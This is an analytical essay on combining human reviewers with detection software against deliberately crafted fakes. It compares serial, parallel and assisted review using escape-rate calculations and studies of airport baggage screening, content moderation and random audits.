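If software is wrong about every item an attacker has prepared, overruling it on those items can only help, however accurate it is on others. A faint pattern added to a picture usually doesn't mislead a human inspector, so people judge such pictures more accurately than the software does, even if the software is more accurate on average. The results for ordinary mistakes may therefore understate the value of human review against this kind of attack.

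However, the inspector still has to look carefully and doesn't know which items an attacker has prepared. After thousands of correct results, the inspector will also trust the one that is wrong. On Sandia's evidence, people are least likely to search an unmarked image when they have built up this trust, and an attacker can choose a cask that is small, distant or partly hidden.

If reviewers judged items without seeing the software's output, that output could not discourage them from searching for deception. But the tie-breaking rule studied by Berger and colleagues, in which a second person decides when the first disagrees with the software, would work badly here. If an attacker always fools the software, a deceptive item is caught only when both people are right. Two people who would each catch 80% of the deceptive items alone would catch only 64% under this rule if their mistakes were independent.

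The closest tests with real attacks measured people and software separately. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, the people who judged the rewritten lies did not see the classifier's answer first, and in the mammogram study, the radiologists did not see the model's diagnosis. Pfründer and colleagues let attackers adapt to a classifier, but nobody then reviewed its decisions.

A direct test would give trained reviewers a few attacked items mixed with many ordinary ones, with and without the fooled software's output. If reviewers caught fewer attacked items with the output than without it, fooling the software would also make them less effective.

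## How should cases be divided between people and machines?

Airports use both serial and assisted review to screen baggage. In serial review, people see only the items that software has flagged. The TSA (2008), the agency responsible for US airport security, describes this arrangement for checked baggage. A machine scans every bag, and officers in a separate room see the image only if the bag triggers an alarm. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes assisted review, in which some X-ray systems mark possible explosives and leave the decision to the screener.

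Parallel review keeps the person's and the software's judgements independent, but it needs a rule for combining them. Berger and colleagues had a second person settle disagreements. A more cautious rule lets either the person or the software stop an item.

### Calculating the escape rate

Suppose the software misses a share m of deceptive items and people miss a share h, and assume for now that their mistakes are independent. Serial review stops a deceptive item only if both catch it, which happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − h). Under the cautious rule for parallel review, a deceptive item escapes only if both miss it.

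serial escape rate = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − h) = m + h − mh

parallel escape rate = mh

Assisted review has no formula in m and h alone, because the software's output changes what people notice. If people miss a share h₁ of the deceptive items that the software flags and h₀ of those it doesn't flag, then

assisted escape rate = (1 − m)·h₁ + m·h₀

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 items are deceptive. The software catches 90% of the deceptive items and wrongly flags 2% of the others, while people catch 70% of the deceptive items they review. In serial review, people confirm 63 of the software's 90 correct flags, so 37 deceptive items escape. In parallel review, people catch 7 of the 10 the software missed, so 3 escape. The table also shows the results when attackers design items to fool the software, which then catches only 5% of them, and when those items are also harder for people to recognise.

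| Arrangement | Software catches 90%, people 70% | Software 5%, people 70% | Software 5%, people 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 escape | 95 | 95 |
| People alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Serial | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Parallel, either may stop | 3 | 29 | 57 |

Serial review lets through more fakes than either the software or people alone. The confirmation step can only release items the software has flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of fakes that escape. Serial review is meant to save work and protect honest people. In the first case, people read about 2,090 flagged items, of which 90 are fakes and 1,998 are false alarms. At a minute each, that takes about 35 hours, while reading all 100,000 items takes nearly 1,700. If people wrongly stop 1% of the ordinary items they read, serial review stops about 20 ordinary items, compared with nearly 3,000 for parallel review.

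The example probably makes parallel review look better than it is, because it assumes that people catch 70% of fakes in both arrangements. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and fakes make up only 0.1% of all items, compared with about 4% of flagged items. Tired reviewers may miss even more.

Assisted review also requires people to look at everything. Suppose there are 100 fakes, and people miss 5% of those the software marks and half of those it doesn't, roughly as in Sandia's search task. They would miss 9 or 10 fakes if the software marked 90, but 48 if it marked only 5. Without seeing the software's output, they would miss 30.

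### What kind of deception remains?

The total number of escapes does not show which fakes got through, so this table divides the same 100 fakes by who would miss them if people and machines both examined every item.

| Who would miss the fake | Software catches 90%, people 70% | Software 5%, people 70% | Software 5%, people 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 27 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Only the software | 7 | 66.5 | 38 |
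| Both | 3 | 28.5 | 57 |
| Neither | 63 | 3.5 | 2 |

Serial review misses everything in the first three rows. In the first case, most of the missed fakes are ones that the software flagged and people then cleared, such as loan documents with mismatched account numbers that a busy reviewer didn't compare. When attackers target the software, more than two-thirds of the missed fakes are ones that a person would have caught by looking at them, such as a picture of a cask with a faint pattern over it.

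The fakes in the third row are the only kind that often get past parallel review. They fool people as well as software, as with a scan from which someone has removed a tumour. Suppose an operator receives 60 ordinary fakes, 30 aimed at the software and 10 aimed at both, and the catch rates are those in the three columns. Serial review would miss about 61 fakes, 16% of them aimed at both. Parallel review would miss 16, 36% of them aimed at both. More reviewers looking for the same clues would catch few of the fakes aimed at both, so the operator may need outside evidence.

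### When both miss the same items

People and software often make mistakes on the same items, for instance because a cask is small or poorly lit. If b is the share of fakes that both miss, the parallel escape rate is b and the serial rate is m + h − b. The two rates add up to m + h, so shared mistakes make parallel review worse and serial review better by the same amount.

In the first case, b could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If people miss every fake that the software misses, 10 fakes escape parallel review instead of 3, and 30 escape serial review instead of 37. Independence matters much less once an attack has made the software nearly useless. If the software misses 95% of fakes and people miss 30%, between 25 and 30 fakes escape parallel review, however much their misses overlap.

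Veterinary researchers have studied this problem because they often run two tests on the same animal. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, measured the overlap as a covariance, the difference between b and the value mh expected from independent tests. They note that positive dependence between the tests' misses reduces the share of infected animals that parallel testing finds. The manual for epiR, a statistics package for epidemiologists, gives an example with two tests for a salmon disease on its page *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*. One test missed 38 of 176 infected subjects and the other missed 13. If the misses had been independent, both tests would have missed about 3 of the same subjects. They both missed 9, about three times as many,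 even though the page calls the covariance of 0.035 small.

Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Alarms to Probabilities*, studied a factory line that used four detectors to find faults in refrigerator compressors from sound recordings. Two of the detectors flagged the same 480 units, and the factory's original grading rule treated such agreement as strong evidence of a fault. But a human reviewer upheld only 21.0% of the agreed alarms they could judge, compared with 40.0% of the alarms from a third detector acting alone. The two detectors were responding to the same harmless knocks and corrupted recordings. Nobody was trying to deceive them, but an operator who combines two image detectors could also mistake a shared error for strong evidence.

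### A comparison using real airport bags

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, compared two arrangements using 33,819 X-ray images from airport checkpoints. They had the original decisions of more than 100 inspectors, ran their own software on the same images, and asked an expert to review both sets of decisions. They then recombined the decisions to simulate each arrangement. In the first, people had to confirm each of the software's flags. In the second, the software's flags were final and people checked everything it had cleared, so either the software or a person could stop a bag.

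| Arrangement | Prohibited items missed, out of 8,627 | Harmless bags stopped | Images people viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 840 (9.7%) | 1,224 | 33,819 |
| Software alone | 339 (3.9%) | 4,952 | 0 |
| People confirm flags | 339 (3.9%) reported | 479 | 13,240 |
| Either may stop | 0 reported | 5,697 | 20,579 |

The reported results for both arrangements are too good. For the first, Huang and colleagues assumed that people would confirm all 8,288 of the software's correct flags, although the inspectors had cleared 840 of those bags. If the inspectors had made the same decisions again, 1,179 items (13.7%) would have got through. An inspector who knows that the software has flagged a bag may look harder, so the true miss rate probably lies between 3.9%, the rate under that assumption, and 13.7%.

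The zero for the second arrangement is correct only if all 19,495 bags that both people and the software cleared were harmless. The expert's tally has no category for items that both missed, but a standard method can estimate their number if the mistakes are independent. People alone caught 339 items, the software alone caught 840, and both caught 7,448, so both should have missed about 339 × 840 / 7,448, or 38. The number would be higher if both tended to miss the same items.

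Even with these corrections, letting either a person or the software stop a bag catches far more prohibited items than requiring a person to confirm the software's flags, but it also stops more than one in five harmless bags. Most of the prohibited items were power banks, which travellers had probably not tried to hide. All of the software's flags were for five common categories of item, while people also stopped 144 bags for rarer items, including knives, tools and mercury. If people looked only at flagged bags, someone smuggling a knife would be more likely to get through. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend the confirmation step only for busy sites such as railway stations and parcel depots.

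### Sending uncertain cases to people

People can't read every post on a large social platform. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes a typical compromise, in which software estimates how harmful each post is and fixed thresholds determine which posts it removes and which go to a person. Reviewers then spend their time on the uncertain cases.

A more elaborate method, learning to defer, trains the software and the routing rule together. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

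total loss = software's loss on the items it keeps + people's loss on the items it passes on

The rule for dividing cases should send an item to a person when the person is likely to do better than the software, which is not always when the software is least certain. In content moderation, for example, people will probably do better on satire because they understand context and implied meanings. But the rule learns from past cases, and an attacker can design an item to resemble those the software handled well.

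Under this kind of routing, confident errors never reach a person. Suppose the 1,000-pixel classifier sends every image with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 to an inspector. An attack that changes each pixel by 0.02 lowers the cask's score from 0.6 to 0.4, so the inspector still sees the image. If the attacker increases the change to just over 0.03, the score falls below 0.3 and the software clears the image without an inspector. Routing by uncertainty therefore makes the attacker change the image about 50% more. This is useful but unlikely to stop him, because neural networks are often very confident about altered images.

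How cases are divided also affects what the software can learn. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* points out that human reviews provide training data only for the posts selected for review. If nobody reviews confident decisions, the developer gets no examples of confident mistakes. The paper proposes an algorithm meant to balance this problem against the harm from unreviewed posts and the delay when too many posts await review.

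An operator can also look for cases where people are likely to disagree with each other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and Chiang, 2024) uses a model trained on moderators' past decisions to find such cases and send them to several moderators. Moderators who tried the system resolved difficult cases more confidently. This may help with borderline posts, but a good fake may look ordinary to everyone and so never be sent to several moderators.

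### Recording the human judgement first

A person who has seen that the software cleared an item may search it less carefully. An operator can avoid this by recording the person's judgement before showing them the software's output. The operator can then also measure the human miss rate separately and, when the truth later becomes known, count the fakes that both the person and the software missed.

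The benefit depends on how disagreements between the reviewer and the software are resolved. If reviewers can withdraw a suspicion after seeing that the software cleared the item, they may still drop correct alarms. It would be safer to keep the first alarm and let someone else resolve it. But Berger and colleagues found that people tend to keep their own first answer even when the software is right. An operator worried about misses should therefore also let the software's flag stand until someone resolves it, whatever the first reviewer thought.

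If people cannot read everything, they can judge a mix of flagged items and randomly chosen unflagged ones without being told which are which. This prevents them from relying on the flag, but it also makes fakes rarer among the items they see. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that attackers can also target reviewers' trust in alarms.

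### Checking a random sample of cleared items

In serial review, the operator sees the software's false alarms every day but has no direct evidence of its misses. This may affect what operators try to improve. When a committee of the US National Academies studied the machines that scan checked bags, the TSA said it was mainly interested in the machines' contribution to false alarms.

The operator can look for misses by having people check a random 5% of the items that the software cleared. In the invented example, that adds about 4,900 items and more than triples the amount people have to read. When attackers target the software and it misses 95 fakes, the sample contains fewer than five of them on average, and people recognise about three. The number of fakes that get through falls only from 97 to 93.

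The check is much more useful as a warning. Without it, the operator would see confirmed fakes fall from 63 to 3 or 4 and might conclude that fewer people were attempting deception. If the check finds three fakes, the operator can estimate that the software cleared about 86 (3 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.7), because the sample covers 5% of cleared cases and people recognise 70% of the fakes in it. An operator that investigates whenever the check finds at least two fakes will do so about 85% of the time when the software has failed this badly, and 5% of the time when it is working normally. The 85% falls to 57% if people recognise only 40% of the fakes, and the check gives no warning of fakes that people never recognise.

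Random sampling works poorly when deception is extremely rare. Euratom's new tool left inspectors with 11 of 700 surveillance events to review. Checking a random 5% of the other 689 would add 34 events and roughly quadruple the work, but would have only about a 5% chance of including a single hidden transfer. Inspectors might do better to check more events in places where a transfer could occur, while keeping the selection unpredictable.

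YouTube uses random checks to estimate how much prohibited content its systems miss. Reviewers judge a sample of videos, and the company calculates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, according to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. In the last quarter of 2020, the estimate was 0.16–0.18%, which YouTube says was more than 70% lower than three years earlier. These figures are YouTube's own and do not measure deception specifically. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Because it is based on views, a harmful video that few people watch barely affects it. The rate can also rise just because the rules have changed. It rose slightly in 2025 after YouTube tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

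The people who check the sample also make mistakes. In the invented example, if they wrongly stop 1% of ordinary items, the check produces about 49 false alarms along with the three fakes. Feng and colleagues encountered this problem when their reviewer listened to recordings of compressors that had not triggered an alarm. The reviewer judged 26 of 195 (13.3%) to need action. To correct for errors, the researchers used a formula from epidemiology:

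true share = (p − f) / (a − f)

Here p is the share of units the reviewer called faulty, a is the share of faulty units the reviewer recognises, and f is the share of sound units the reviewer calls faulty. The estimate of a comes from a test of 50 difficult recordings, which secretly included recordings of units with deliberately installed faults. With undecided answers excluded, the reviewer recognised 19 of 21 faulty units but called 11 of 19 sound ones faulty.

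Feng and colleagues reasoned that f must be far lower on ordinary recordings and assumed it was 5–10%, which gives a true share of 4–10%. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to about 15%. Even at 4%, well over 1,500 units needing action would have passed the detectors, which is a serious problem even though its exact size is uncertain.

### Seeding known fakes

Operators can measure miss rates more directly by adding items whose true status they already know. Threat image projection, in which airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, also serves this purpose. The system records whether the screener reacts and then reveals whether the threat was artificial.

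Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The inserted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding the artificial threats had nearly 50% higher odds of success in the covert tests.

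The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, but did better on the inserted images. One reason may be that some of the images look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that about a third of such images at one airport looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. Screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

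Measuring one screener's performance reliably takes many test images. In the first half-year, 93 inserted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored highly, the same reliability required 189 images. For decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 159 to 324 images.

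Buser and colleagues warn that seeding can also encourage bad habits, because a screener who sees only artificial threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained none of these. They consider covert tests a necessary addition, both for this reason and because such tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs.

What the test measures depends on where the operator inserts the fakes. The X-ray machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so the results describe people working without automated detection. In serial review, fakes added after the software has flagged items test only the people who confirm its flags. To measure the escape rate of the whole system, the operator has to submit fakes at the start, indistinguishable from ordinary items. Some should be new fakes designed to fool the current software, because old ones would still show a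 90% catch rate after attackers had learned to reduce the rate for their own items to 5%.
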